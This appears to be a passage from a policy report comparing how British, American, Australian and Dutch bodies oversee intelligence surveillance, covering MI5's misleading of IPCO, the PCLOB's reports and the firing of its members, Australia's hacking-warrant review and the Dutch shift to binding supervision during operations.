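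The double lock came into force for most warrants on 31 May 2018, two weeks after MI5 had assured the Home Office that it would be ready to comply fully. Judges now joined ministers in approving warrants without knowing about the failures. On 30 October a paper for MI5's executive board warned that the Commissioner might refuse further warrants until the agency fixed the system. Four weeks later MI5 told the Home Office there was no need to brief the Home Secretary. Neither the Investigatory Powers Tribunal nor a separate government review found that officers had deliberately hidden anything. Still, the episode shows that an overseer's power to stop an agency's work gives the agency a strong reason to follow the rules, but also a reason to delay admitting it has broken them.

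MI5 briefed the Commissioner, then Sir Adrian Fulford, on 27 February 2019, using slides that it collected before he left. Fulford demanded a written account, received it on 11 March and sent in inspectors a week later. On 5 April Fulford (2019), in *Decision; the [TE] and Compliance*, wrote that judges had approved warrants "on an incomplete understanding of the true factual position". MI5 had also given the commissioners misleading information during their training.

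He let MI5's work continue, accepting that it could handle new data lawfully if it made the changes it had promised and inspectors could check them. He placed its use of the system in what he called "special measures", with frequent inspections and direct access to staff. He warned that the judges would probably refuse warrants for data held there if MI5 could not keep reassuring IPCO. By October 2019 inspectors considered the system fit for purpose, though MI5 had only begun to delete the old material.

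The criticism that IPCO marks its own work looks weak in this case. Its inspectors reported failures that reflected badly on warrants its own judges had approved, and Fulford acknowledged this in writing. He could also threaten to refuse the next warrant, which an inspector with no say over approvals could not have done. But the inspection took place only because MI5 had come forward. Fulford admitted that in many areas his office was "dependent on staff being trusted to act in a lawful manner", with inspectors checking afterwards.

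In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that ministers had issued unlawful warrants between late 2014 and 5 April 2019. It called the Home Secretary's failure to ask about the reported risks irrational. Irrationality is a narrow judicial review test, but it was enough to find the warrants unlawful once the facts were known. A stricter test would probably not have helped the commissioners in 2018, because they did not have those facts.

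The ruling came nearly four years after MI5's admission and had limited practical effect. Euronews (2023) reported that the Tribunal refused to cancel any warrants or order MI5 to delete data, and dismissed a wider challenge to the Act's safeguards.

### Agent X

MI5 later misled IPCO's inspectors as well. Agent X is the courts' name for a neo-Nazi who worked as an MI5 informant and abused his partner, known as Beth. In 2022 the Attorney General went to court to stop the BBC from identifying him. An MI5 officer had told a BBC journalist that X was an informant, but a senior MI5 officer testified that the agency had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informants are when dealing with the journalist.

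IPCO inspected MI5's handling of X in 2022. The BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* reports that an early draft of IPCO's report contradicted what MI5 had told the court, but the final version did not. MI5 had assured the inspectors that it had followed the policy, and they dropped their correct conclusion. The High Court recorded that it learned the truth only because the journalist produced notes and recordings of his conversations.

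MI5 admitted in January 2025 that the evidence was false. Two inquiries, one internal and one commissioned by the Home Secretary, cleared it of deliberate wrongdoing. On 2 July the High Court rejected both and recommended an investigation under Leveson, as the BBC's *MI5 false evidence was a serious failing, Cooper says* reported. IPCO was in an odd position because it was one of the bodies MI5 had misled. Leveson gave the job to his deputy, Sir John Goldring, supported by a barrister. The small team also included an IPCO inspector, as Leveson told the Attorney General in IPCO's *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court*.

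IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises Goldring's findings, which appeared in July 2026. He found "serious and systemic failures". The officer who had spoken to the journalist knew throughout what he had done and never reported it. Others at MI5 also knew that someone had broken the policy, and the file on X contained evidence that should have raised questions. Lawyers had not explained the duty of candour to the staff whose information went into witness statements.

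MI5 gave IPCO the same wrong assurance twice, relying on answers it had already given to the court and to security-cleared lawyers in the case. The second assurance therefore did not independently confirm the first. The inspectors would have done better to trust the documents over MI5's explanation of them. A judge deciding on a warrant has less chance to check an agency's explanation against the documents.

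MI5 apologised to Beth and paid her compensation. Its director general began reforms, which IPCO will monitor. Newsday reported that the Home Secretary had promised urgent action to strengthen oversight of the agency. Leveson said failures of candour "undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability".

IPCO would not have published findings like these if it were protecting MI5. The objection that it is judging its own work is stronger when applied to IPCO's own performance. The BBC had asked how easily the office accepts false assurances, but the core findings in IPCO's summary concern only MI5 and the lawyers. An outside investigator would have been better placed to ask why the inspectors dropped a correct conclusion.

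## The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a US agency that studies surveillance programmes, mostly once they are running, and reports its views to the President and Congress. Unlike IPCO, which can refuse a warrant, the board cannot refuse to authorise surveillance. Congress created it in 2004, after the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended such a board, and made it an independent agency in 2007.

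### Members, access and remit

The board has five seats. The President nominates the members and the Senate confirms them for staggered six-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. The chair works full time and the others part time. The board needs a quorum of three members to vote on a report.

The board has broad access to information but little power to act on it. Agencies must give it all relevant records, including classified ones, and let it interview their staff, although Congress excluded covert operations in 2015. If the board wants documents from a private company, it has to ask the Attorney General to issue a subpoena. Once it has the facts, it can only publish them, brief Congress and recommend changes.

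The law also confines the board largely to measures against terrorism. A chip registry built to enforce export controls would probably fall outside its remit, but an FBI search of cloud records for a terrorist group designing a pathogen could fall within it. The board has also examined programmes that serve several purposes, such as Section 702 surveillance, which covers foreign governments and drug traffickers as well as terrorists. A registry that BIS shared with counterterrorism analysts might therefore qualify for review. Congress would have to widen the law to guarantee that the board could review chip registries.

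### The phone-records report

After Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013, a group of senators and President Obama asked the board to look into the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The board held a public workshop in July and a hearing in November, took classified briefings from the agencies, and studied the surveillance court's orders. It published its report in January 2014.

To judge the programme's usefulness, the board reviewed 12 terrorism cases in which officials said the records had helped. For each case, it asked whether investigators had learned anything from the records that they did not already know or could not have learned by ordinary means. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In one case, investigators had arguably used the records to identify an unknown suspect, a man in San Diego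 who sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

Officials replied that the records were also useful for ruling out an American connection to a foreign plot. The board accepted that this had some value, but not enough to justify keeping everyone's call records. The board's case-by-case check was a far better test of the programme's value than the sworn statement that the surveillance court had requested from the FBI's director in 2009.

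On legality, the members split three to two. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the anti-terrorism law of 2001, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to an investigation. The majority thought that the programme did not fit this law in four ways:

- The NSA collected the records without linking them to any particular investigation.
- Almost every call record in the country could not be "relevant" to one.
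- The law covered records that already existed, whereas the phone companies had to send new ones every day.
- The law allowed the FBI to receive records, but these went to the NSA.

The two dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, considered the government's reading reasonable, noted that judges had accepted it many times, and thought the courts should settle the question. But until August 2013, more than seven years after first approving the programme, the surveillance court had not written an opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed it. Its approvals therefore gave the five-member advisory board less reason to hold back than repeated approval by judges normally would. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York agreed with the board's majority that the law did not authorise the collection.

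Congress passed the USA Freedom Act the following month. Under the Act, phone companies would keep their own records, and the government would need a court order naming a specific search term, such as a phone number, to obtain any. The Act also created the panel of outside advisers to the surveillance court, though the board had recommended a somewhat stronger version. The board was only partly responsible for these changes, since a panel appointed by Obama had also urged an end to bulk collection, and the approaching expiry of Section 215 forced Congress to act. The NSA gave up the replacement system in 2019. The board later found that the system had cost about $100 million and had produced unique information only twice.

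### How much of its advice the government took

The board's report on phone records contained 12 recommendations, and its first report on Section 702, in July 2014, contained 10. In February 2016 the board judged that the government had carried out all 22 in full or in part, or had taken significant steps towards doing so. An implementation rate of 100% is generous, because it counts recommendations that agencies had only begun to follow.

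The board recommended that the government end the phone-records programme. The President could have done this without Congress, but a year later the board complained that he had not. A court with the same findings could have stopped the collection within days, but it continued until November 2015, 22 months after the board's report.

### Two views of Section 702

The 2014 report on Section 702 was much less critical than the one on phone records. All five members agreed that the law authorised the core of the programme and that the programme was valuable. They did not regard it as bulk collection, because analysts choose each foreign target individually. They were less comfortable with two practices that affected Americans: collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, and searching the stored data for Americans' names. They thought these practices came close to the limit of what the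 Constitution allows, but disagreed about the remedy. Two of the five wanted a court to approve searches for Americans.

By September 2023 the board still considered the programme valuable, but a majority of three members wanted the surveillance court to approve such searches before agents could read the results. The three had seen little justification for the nearly five million searches that the FBI ran from 2019 to 2022. The other two members, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, dissented. They favoured reforms inside the FBI and feared that a court requirement would slow urgent investigations.

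The board's membership changed completely between the two reports, which may account for some of the shift. The evidence had also changed. By the second report, the surveillance court had documented widespread improper searches by the FBI. In 2017, the NSA had also stopped collecting messages that only mentioned a target, after repeated violations of the court's rules. Both developments supported doubts the board had raised in 2014.

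A detailed report can give both sides of a debate facts, but politicians still make the decision. Congress followed the dissenters on the main question when the House rejected a warrant requirement in April 2024 on a 212–212 tie. Congress did tighten the FBI's internal approvals and ban the collection of messages that only mention a target.

### The removals

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's second inauguration, the White House told the board's three Democratic members to resign within two days or lose their posts. They did not resign, and the White House fired them. Only Williams remained, so the board lost its quorum.

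Two of the three, the lawyer Travis LeBlanc and the computer scientist Edward Felten, sued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* traces the case. Judge Reggie Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's phone-records violations in 2009, ruled on 21 May 2025 that the firings were unlawful and ordered the board to treat both men as members. The appeals court suspended his order on 1 July. Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported that in October the court put the case on hold pending the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

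The administration's argument begins with the Constitution, which gives "the executive power" to the President. Voters can hold the President responsible for how officials use that power only if he can dismiss them. An official he cannot dismiss is, in practice, accountable to no one the public elected. This is a serious argument, and it applies to presidents of either party.

The administration also argued, more narrowly, that the law that set up the board did not protect its members from removal. Congress placed the board in the executive branch and wrote no limit on firing its members. The Justice Department told the appeals court that Congress would hardly have created such an important protection by implication in 2007, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). LeBlanc and Felten replied that Congress had given members fixed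 terms and deleted a line saying that they served at the President's "pleasure", according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). Walton had likewise found that the protection was implied.

The administration probably has the better argument on the wording of the law, though the deletion is good evidence that Congress wanted the board to be independent. Congress can write explicit protection from removal, as it did for the FTC, and the Supreme Court has demanded clear language. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the order suspending Walton's ruling, three D.C. Circuit judges added that courts have inferred such protection only for bodies that decide cases; the board only analyses and advises.

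### After *Slaughter*

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that Congress could not stop the President from firing FTC commissioners at will. It overruled a 1935 decision that had allowed such limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority said an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties". The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the founders disagreed about it. She also asked why the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in a separate ruling that day, should be an exception.

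The privacy board does none of the things the majority listed. It cannot regulate, fine or sue anyone, so the constitutional case for firing its members is weaker than for firing an FTC commissioner. In a passage quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, Chief Justice Roberts also wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". He added that it may not force them on the President. The board fits neither category neatly, because it advises Congress but belongs to the executive branch.

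Some limits on firing have survived. On 10 November 2026, Pillard (2026), in *Abramowitz v. Lake*, wrote for a panel of the same appeals court that the government could not dismiss the director of Voice of America, the state-funded broadcaster, without a separate board's approval. The ruling helps LeBlanc and Felten only modestly, because that limit was written into the law and the director did not head an independent agency.

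Felten and LeBlanc's appeal was still undecided in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to rule for them. Even a complete victory would come too late to restore the board's quorum, because Walton's order would have let Felten serve only until 29 January 2026. LeBlanc, whose term runs to 2028, and Williams would make two members, one short of a quorum. The President could nominate new members to restore it, but unless the courts side with LeBlanc, he could fire them too if he disliked a report. The surveillance court's judges do not face that risk, because they are federal judges with life tenure.

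### What the staff can do alone

The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published the board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) on 2 April 2026, before Congress let Section 702 lapse that June. The full board had approved the project in December 2024, just before the removals, and an earlier policy on working without a quorum allowed the staff to publish the report without a vote. The staff also sent a longer, classified version to the White House, the agencies and Congress.

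The report covers only changes since 2023. The staff concluded that the country is safer with Section 702 and that the 2024 reforms appear to be working. They found that 98.5% of the FBI's searches for Americans between April and November 2024 followed the rules, as did at least 99.82% of the NSA's targeting decisions from 2021 to 2024.

They also reported that FBI searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. Officials told them that the FBI's total searches fell steeply partly because of paperwork and agents' fear of punishment for mistakes, so some agents may be avoiding searches they ought to make. A member of Congress could use findings like these, which also show that a board without a quorum can still collect figures from secretive agencies.

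The compliance rates are less reassuring than they look, because they come from reviews by the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies, and the FBI's figure covers months when its agents still had the unaudited filtering tool. The staff described the FBI's use of that tool as "previous", although the surveillance court had reportedly objected to a similar tool two weeks earlier, in its secret March opinion. The staff's public summary cites the court's 2025 opinion, not the March one, to support its favourable view of the FBI. The classified version may discuss the March opinion.

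The 2026 report also gave the public less argument than the 2023 report, which contained 19 recommendations and a long dissent, so readers could compare two opposing views of the same classified evidence. The 2026 report has no section of recommendations and no dissent, and the only board member it names is Williams, who was in the minority in 2023. The staff may also run out of projects if each one needs the approval of a full board to begin.

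## Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor

The Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM) is a single official who reviews whether Australia's security laws are still justified. The INSLM examines whole laws, whereas the US privacy board mostly studies programmes and Britain's commissioners approve warrants. If a country created a chip registry by law, a similar office could later judge whether the country still needed it.

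### The Monitor's job

Parliament created the office in 2010. The Monitor considers whether a law is still necessary, is proportionate to the threat and protects people's rights. The Monitor can read classified material, compel answers to questions and hold hearings in public or in private. Jake Blight, who took office in November 2023 for a three-year term, was the first full-time Monitor.

Each report goes to the Attorney-General, who must present it to Parliament within 30 days or 15 sitting days, whichever comes first. If the report contains secrets, the Monitor also supplies a version without them. A minister therefore cannot withhold an unwelcome report indefinitely, although ministers generally use most of the time allowed, according to the INSLM website. The government does not have to follow the Monitor's advice.

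The Monitor does not examine individual operations. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security does that for the intelligence agencies, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman does it for most police surveillance.

The office has only one member, so it cannot lose its quorum as the US privacy board did in January 2025. It also cannot produce a dissent, though public submissions and hearings partly make up for that.

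### Orders to companies

On 6 December 2018 Parliament passed a law on technical help from communications companies, with 167 amendments the government had moved that day. An agency can ask a company for voluntary help or order it to give help it is already able to provide. The Attorney-General, with the agreement of the communications minister, can also order a company to build a new capability. The law bars orders that would create a "systemic weakness", roughly a flaw that would expose other customers as well as the suspect. Nobody independent of the government had to approve an order, whereas in Britain a judge must approve comparable notices.

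Parliament's intelligence committee asked James Renwick, then the Monitor, to review the law. He finished on 30 June 2020 and concluded in *A report concerning the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access)* that most of the law was necessary, but that it would be proportionate only if an independent body approved the compulsory orders.

Renwick wanted an independent approver partly because almost everyone outside government who made a submission wanted one, and some said that the lack of one was their main concern. Deciding whether an order would create a systemic weakness also takes technical knowledge, and he wanted an independent ruling on such questions. He added that digital powers need stronger safeguards than physical searches because nobody can be sure how widely their effects will spread, and because they can damage the trust of people who are not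 under investigation.

The government replied that the existing conditions on orders worked well. It also argued that an order gives an agency only technical access, since the agency still needs a warrant to read anyone's messages. Renwick did not accept this distinction, and he seems right. A judge who approves a warrant considers the intrusion on a particular suspect, but a new capability may affect every customer of the company and remain in place after the case ends.

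Renwick proposed that a tribunal should approve the orders. A retired judge, with the new title of Investigatory Powers Commissioner, would sit on the tribunal and have access to technical advisers. The commissioner would also monitor how agencies used the orders and issue guidelines. The same office would therefore both approve the orders and monitor their use, as in Britain.

The Monitor left voluntary requests to the agencies. Agencies rarely used the compulsory orders and relied on requests instead, according to iTnews' *Australia's anti-encryption laws need judicial oversight*. An approver with no say over requests would therefore have seen only a small part of the activity. Critics considered the requests coercive, since a company might agree only because of what could follow a refusal.

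The law firm Holding Redlich reported that the Attorney-General refused to respond until the parliamentary committee finished its own review of the law, due by 30 September 2020. In December 2024, Blight discussed the British model with academics, lawyers and civil liberties groups as something Australia might still adopt.

### Three hacking warrants

In August 2021 Parliament created three new warrants for the Australian Federal Police and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission, which gathers intelligence on organised crime:

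- A data disruption warrant lets officers alter or delete data to stop a crime.
- A network activity warrant lets them collect intelligence from the devices of an online group. The group can include anyone who uses the same electronic service, whether or not the agency suspects that person of a crime.
- An account takeover warrant lets them seize control of someone's online account to gather evidence.

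The law required the Monitor to review these powers. Blight questioned both agencies in private in July 2024, published an issues paper and held two days of public hearings in February 2025. He delivered his report in July 2025.

The agencies had used the powers sparingly. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Issues Paper* (2024) counted 21 warrants in the first three years. AAP's *Secret surveillance powers probe targets privacy fears* reported that three were for data disruption and 11 for account takeover, which leaves seven for network activity. In 2024–25 the agencies obtained another four data disruption warrants and one network activity warrant, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Surveillance Devices Act 2004 Annual Report 2024–25*, and four account takeover warrants, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Account Takeover Warrants Annual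 Report 2024–25*.

The first 21 warrants led to only one known arrest. This is weak evidence that the powers are ineffective, because police use data disruption when they cannot realistically prosecute, and courts generally cannot hear evidence from network activity warrants. Blight concluded that the powers were effective and that other warrants would probably have failed in some of the same cases. But he relied partly on private hearings and classified reports, so the public cannot check much of this. He recommended that the agencies publish a yearly statement of what each type of warrant had achieved.

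### Who should issue the warrants

Blight was much more critical of the way the agencies obtained the warrants. In INSLM's *Cyber-power safeguards not fit for purpose*, he said the process dated from the physical searches of more than a century ago. The owner of a searched house usually knows about the search and can challenge it in court, but people whose devices the police have hacked rarely find out. The material also seldom reaches a trial where a defence lawyer could question how the police got it.

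Magistrates issue the account takeover warrants. A judge or a member of the Administrative Review Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, can issue the other two types, but in practice a small group of tribunal members had issued all of them. Brookes, in *Hacking powers handed out without safeguard, review finds*, reported that these members did the work on top of their normal caseload, without relevant training or technical advice. Blight called the reliance on them "inappropriate and unsustainable". In 2024–25, 59 judges and 51 tribunal members were eligible to issue warrants, so the reliance was not due to a shortage of eligible judges.

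Nobody refused an application in the first three years. In 2024–25, while Blight's review was under way, one network activity application failed, and a tribunal member made the police supply more information before granting a data disruption warrant. The review may have encouraged closer scrutiny, but two cases are too few to tell.

Blight wanted retired judges to issue all three types of warrant, with help from technical advisers and public interest monitors. Public interest monitors, who already exist in Queensland and Victoria, are officials who comment on draft applications and can argue against them. They would also tell the judges what inspectors had found from checking earlier warrants. Participants at the December 2024 meeting, summarised in INSLM's *Identify, takeover and disrupt*, noted that inspectors had no obvious way to pass these findings to the people issuing warrants. American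 and British judges have repeatedly approved surveillance without knowing that an agency had broken the rules. Regular reports from inspectors would help judges learn of such breaches, though only those the inspectors had found.

Participants also saw difficulties with copying Britain. Australia may have fewer retired senior judges willing to do the work, and its size makes a central office less convenient. Some suggested recruiting retired judges from the state courts as well.

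### The government's reply

The Australian Government (2025) presented its reply, dated November 2025, to Parliament on 10 February 2026. It agreed to four of Blight's 21 recommendations and to parts of two others. It "noted" the remaining 15, which commits it only to considering them further.

| Recommendation | Reply |
|---|---|
| Police keep all three warrants; the intelligence commission gives up data disruption | Agreed |
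| Network activity warrants last up to six months instead of 90 days | Agreed |
| Prosecutors can disclose network activity material that helps a defendant | Agreed |
| Inspectors, public interest monitors and technical advisers can share information | Agreed |
| Retired judges issue the warrants | Noted |
| Public interest monitors examine applications | Noted |
| Agencies have a legal duty to disclose facts that weaken their case | Noted |
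| Warrants are available only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least five years, up from three | Noted |

The four recommendations that the government accepted in full mostly let the agencies keep or extend their powers. Blight had made all four conditional on a new system for issuing warrants, which the government noted but did not accept. The government said it would extend the powers, which were due to expire on 4 September 2026, while it considered the safeguards.

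The government's main reason was that the agencies often use these warrants alongside phone taps and listening devices, and it wanted to settle consistent rules for all of them together. It also doubted that an independent body would be practical for so few warrants, and worried that public interest monitors might delay urgent ones. It pointed out that Blight had found no evidence that either agency had been less than candid in its applications.

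The consistency argument is a weak reason for waiting, although it would be odd to set up a panel of retired judges for about nine warrants a year while tribunal members went on approving most phone taps. The wider reform began in 2020 as a two-year project, has since moved between departments twice, and was still unfinished when the government replied. Blight had also offered the fallback of using serving judges with the same expert support. Participants at his meeting thought that so few warrants would take up little of the judges' time, so the government could have adopted at least the fallback without waiting.

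The 2021 law sometimes prevented prosecutors from telling a defendant about network activity material that pointed to innocence. Parliament fixed this in an amendment that took effect on 5 November 2025, nine weeks after Blight's report became public. The problem was narrow and threatened the fairness of trials, and fixing it did not require a new institution.

### Wider powers to start reviews

Until December 2025, the Monitor could start reviews on its own initiative only for certain terrorism-related laws. Other reviews had to be required by law or referred to the Monitor. Renwick's review followed a referral from a parliamentary committee, and the 2021 law required Blight's. A 2024 independent review of the intelligence agencies recommended removing this limit.

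Since 5 December 2025, the Parliament of Australia's *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Act 2025* (2025) has allowed the Monitor to choose to review any federal law to the extent that it relates to counter-terrorism or national security. Nobody may direct how the Monitor does the job. The Monitor could probably review an Australian law that tracked AI chips to keep them from foreign armed forces.

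The same Act extended the Inspector-General's oversight to the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission and to the intelligence work of the federal police and two other bodies, as a 2017 review had recommended. According to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security, bills in 2020 and 2023 that would have made some or all of these changes lapsed when those parliaments ended. The change to the Monitor's own powers came less than a year after the recommendation for it was published.

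### How long legislative review takes

The times in this table run from the passage of each law:

| Step | Orders to companies | Hacking warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament passes the law | December 2018 | August 2021 |
| Monitor finishes the report | June 2020 (1.6 years) | July 2025 (3.9 years) |
| Government replies | Postponed in 2020 | February 2026 (4.5 years) |
| New approval system | Not adopted by December 2024 (6 years) | Not adopted by February 2026 (4.5 years) |

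The Monitor caused only part of the delay. Blight took about a year from his first private hearing to his report, and his next review, on the legal definition of terrorism, took more than a year. Parliament had chosen to let the hacking powers run for several years before he reported. Once he had reported, the timing depended on the government. The 2025 Act sets a deadline for publishing the Monitor's reports but none for responding to them. The government responded seven months after Blight delivered his report, and he thanked it for responding promptly.

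The expiry date on the hacking powers was meant to force a decision about them, as an expiry date had helped to do for the US phone-records law. The Australian government planned to extend the powers first and decide on the safeguards later, which removed most of the pressure to decide. An expiry date would work better if Parliament could not renew a power until the government had responded to the review.

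This pace is too slow for the telemetry rule. An agency could raise the frequency of location checks several times before a Monitor reported on the first increase. It might also make such changes in a technical specification, which the Monitor could examine as part of the law's operation but might not notice.

The office is better suited to questions that change slowly, such as whether a country needs a chip registry and who should approve access to it. Blight's main criticism, of a warrant process over a century old, would have been just as valid a year earlier or later.

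The sooner a law is reviewed, the less evidence the reviewer usually has. Renwick reported after 19 months and had to predict the effects of powers that agencies had not yet used. Blight waited almost four years and still had only a few dozen warrants to study. This would be less of a problem with telemetry, because thousands of chips would start sending data on the first day. Within months, a reviewer could see how much data the agency had collected, how many small firms the data covered and how often anyone had used it.

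## The Dutch move from prior approval to supervision during operations

In the Netherlands, an independent committee has had to approve most hacking and wiretaps by the intelligence agencies since 2018. In July 2024 a temporary act gave part of that committee's work to a second body, which supervises operations while they are under way and can now order the agencies to stop some of them. The same agencies work under both systems, so the Dutch case allows a more direct comparison of early and later checks than the American, British or Australian cases do.

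### Two committees

The Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 covers the General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD) and its military counterpart, the MIVD. Since May 2018, it has let them tap internet cables in bulk, which mostly collects data about people nobody is investigating. In an advisory referendum that March, 49.44% of voters opposed the act and 46.55% supported it, according to the *Memorie van toelichting*, a memorandum to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The government kept the act but made concessions, such as promising to filter out traffic from popular streaming and download services like Netflix and BitTorrent before analysts could use it.

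An agency that wants to hack a computer first needs permission from its minister. The Investigatory Powers Review Committee (TIB) then decides whether that permission is lawful. Two of its three members have long experience in the judiciary, and the third is a technical expert. The committee checks whether the operation is necessary, proportionate, as targeted as possible and the least intrusive way to get the information, and whether the request meets the act's formal requirements. If the committee refuses, the agency cannot go ahead. Permission usually lasts three months, and a request for renewal must state what the operation has produced.

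The Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) examines what the agencies do during and after an operation. Its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), explains that its staff can search the agencies' computer systems directly and question employees under oath. Under the 2017 act, however, it can do no more than criticise an operation it considers unlawful. In December 2023 it told the agencies that some of their cybersecurity partnerships with companies had no proper legal basis. The ministers disagreed, and fourteen months later the committee took the matter to Parliament. At the end of 2025 it was still waiting for the agencies to finish new rules.

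### The complaint about speed

Suppose the MIVD is watching Russian hackers through a server they have rented. If they move to another server overnight, the MIVD has to write a new request, get the minister's signature and wait for the TIB. By the time it has permission, the hackers may have moved again. Supporters of a change also argued that nobody can fully describe a hack in advance, because computer systems usually have several layers of security and an outsider sees little beyond the first.

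According to its annual report for 2025, the TIB handles almost 100 requests a week, about 96% of them within a week of the minister's decision. In urgent cases, the 2017 act lets the agency start as soon as the minister gives permission orally. The TIB rules afterwards, and if it refuses, the agency must destroy everything it has collected.

In July 2024 both committees complained that in most urgent cases over the previous six months, the TIB had not received the written request as promptly as the law requires. Longer delays make it harder to find and destroy all the data. Most requests now arrive quickly, and urgent cases fell from 5.7% of the TIB's caseload in 2023 to 2.9% in 2025.

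Even a week is too long if the target can change servers in minutes, and an urgent request still needs a minister's approval and a full set of papers. The agencies' complaint is therefore convincing for changes within an operation that the TIB has already approved, but much weaker for the decision to start an operation.

Bert Hubert, then the TIB's technical member, resigned in 2022 in protest at the government's plans to take away part of the committee's control over hacking, including its review of technical risks, which was his speciality. A hack can damage an innocent company's system, and a supervisor who discovers this later can order the agency to delete its data but cannot undo the damage. Critics accepted binding supervision itself but disputed whether it should replace prior approval. The digital rights campaigner Ton Siedsma had asked the government to introduce binding supervision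 in a response to the draft of the 2017 act.

### What the temporary act changed

Most of the temporary act applies only to investigations of countries with an offensive cyber programme, mainly Russia and China, but its rules on stored bulk data and live location data apply to all investigations.

| Step | Before | Under the temporary act |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a computer system before a hack | TIB approves first | Head of the agency approves; CTIVD can stop it |
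| Technical risks of a hack | TIB reviews them first | CTIVD supervises them during the hack |
| Adding a target's new device or account to a running hack or wiretap | New request | Agency adds it and notifies CTIVD |
| Sampling internet cables to find useful traffic | TIB approves, with reasons for each customer channel | TIB approves, without those reasons |
| Keeping a bulk dataset for longer | Fixed time limit | Extensions of a year, which CTIVD can block |
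| Collecting live traffic and location data | No TIB approval | TIB approves first |

The last change made oversight stricter, because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that such collection needs a prior check.

In the areas that the act moved to its oversight, the CTIVD can now rule that an agency is acting unlawfully and then end the use of the power, have the data deleted, or both. The act also lets the two committees share what they know about operations it covers. Australian experts had identified the lack of a way to share such information as a weakness of their own system.

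The CTIVD has no binding power over one of the most intrusive steps, the sharing of unexamined data from cable sampling with foreign partners. Agencies may share this data five days after telling the CTIVD, which can only advise the minister against it. The CTIVD told Parliament in December 2025 that this exception was illogical. It has a good case, because no Dutch authority can make a foreign agency delete its copy.

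### Waiting for the supervisor

The new system started slowly because the CTIVD was not ready. The government had promised it ten extra staff in 2022, but the CTIVD had no room for them until it moved into temporary offices in April 2025. It supervised the bulk datasets from the start, but it took until 1 October 2025, fifteen months after the act took effect, to cover nearly all of its new duties.

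The TIB refused to assess requests under the act unless the CTIVD could supervise the resulting operations, so the agencies had to leave several of their new powers largely unused. They tried the rule on adding devices and accounts in only three requests, and the rule on technical risks in one. Without the TIB's condition, the agencies might have been free to use the new powers more than a year before anyone could properly check how they used them.

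As of December 2025, the agencies had still not used a further power, the automated analysis of bulk-intercepted data about who communicated with whom. Both committees disagreed with the agencies about what the law allows.

### The right to appeal

Ministers could not appeal the TIB's decisions under the 2017 act. The temporary act allows them to appeal binding decisions by either committee to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

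The Minister of Defence brought the first case, about bulk interception that did not involve cables. On 9 May 2025 the court overturned the TIB's refusal and told it to decide again on the correct facts, because the TIB had misunderstood how far the minister's permission went and how the MIVD would reduce the data it collected. Judges in the American surveillance court had also misunderstood the facts, but their mistakes led them to approve applications. The TIB's mistake led to a refusal, which the government knew about and could contest.

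The right to appeal has also slowed the committee down. In a letter to Parliament, the TIB (2025) wrote that it used to explain only why it had refused a request, but now has to set out every legal point in case the minister appeals. Some decisions under the act took more than four weeks, which delayed a few of the operations the act was meant to speed up. The ministers want the permanent law to set a deadline for decisions.

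In one case the TIB expected to refuse the renewal of an operation that had been running for years. An appeal might have interrupted the operation, so the TIB suggested that the agency also apply under the older 2017 act. It approved that request at once and refused the renewal. This was practical, but strangely the operation continued under the law that the agencies considered too restrictive.

### Refusals before and after

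The TIB's annual report for 2024, the TIB (2025), counted 4,445 decisions. *Toename inzet bijzondere bevoegdheden door inlichtingendiensten*, by the trade publication Security Management, put the refusals at 159 and the rise in requests since 2023 at more than 30%. The following year the TIB refused more requests, both in number and as a share:

| | Requests | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
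| 2024 | 4,445 | 159 | 3.6% |
| 2025 | 4,615 | 206 | 4.5% |
| 2025, temporary act only | 70 | 3 | 4.3% |

The temporary act applied to only 1.5% of the requests in 2025, and the TIB refused those about as often as the rest, so the act did not cause the increase. Some of the increase came from carelessness. The TIB classed over a quarter of its refusals of AIVD requests and about 15% of its refusals of MIVD requests as avoidable, for example because a request left out required information. It linked this partly to the AIVD's decision to do less internal legal checking.

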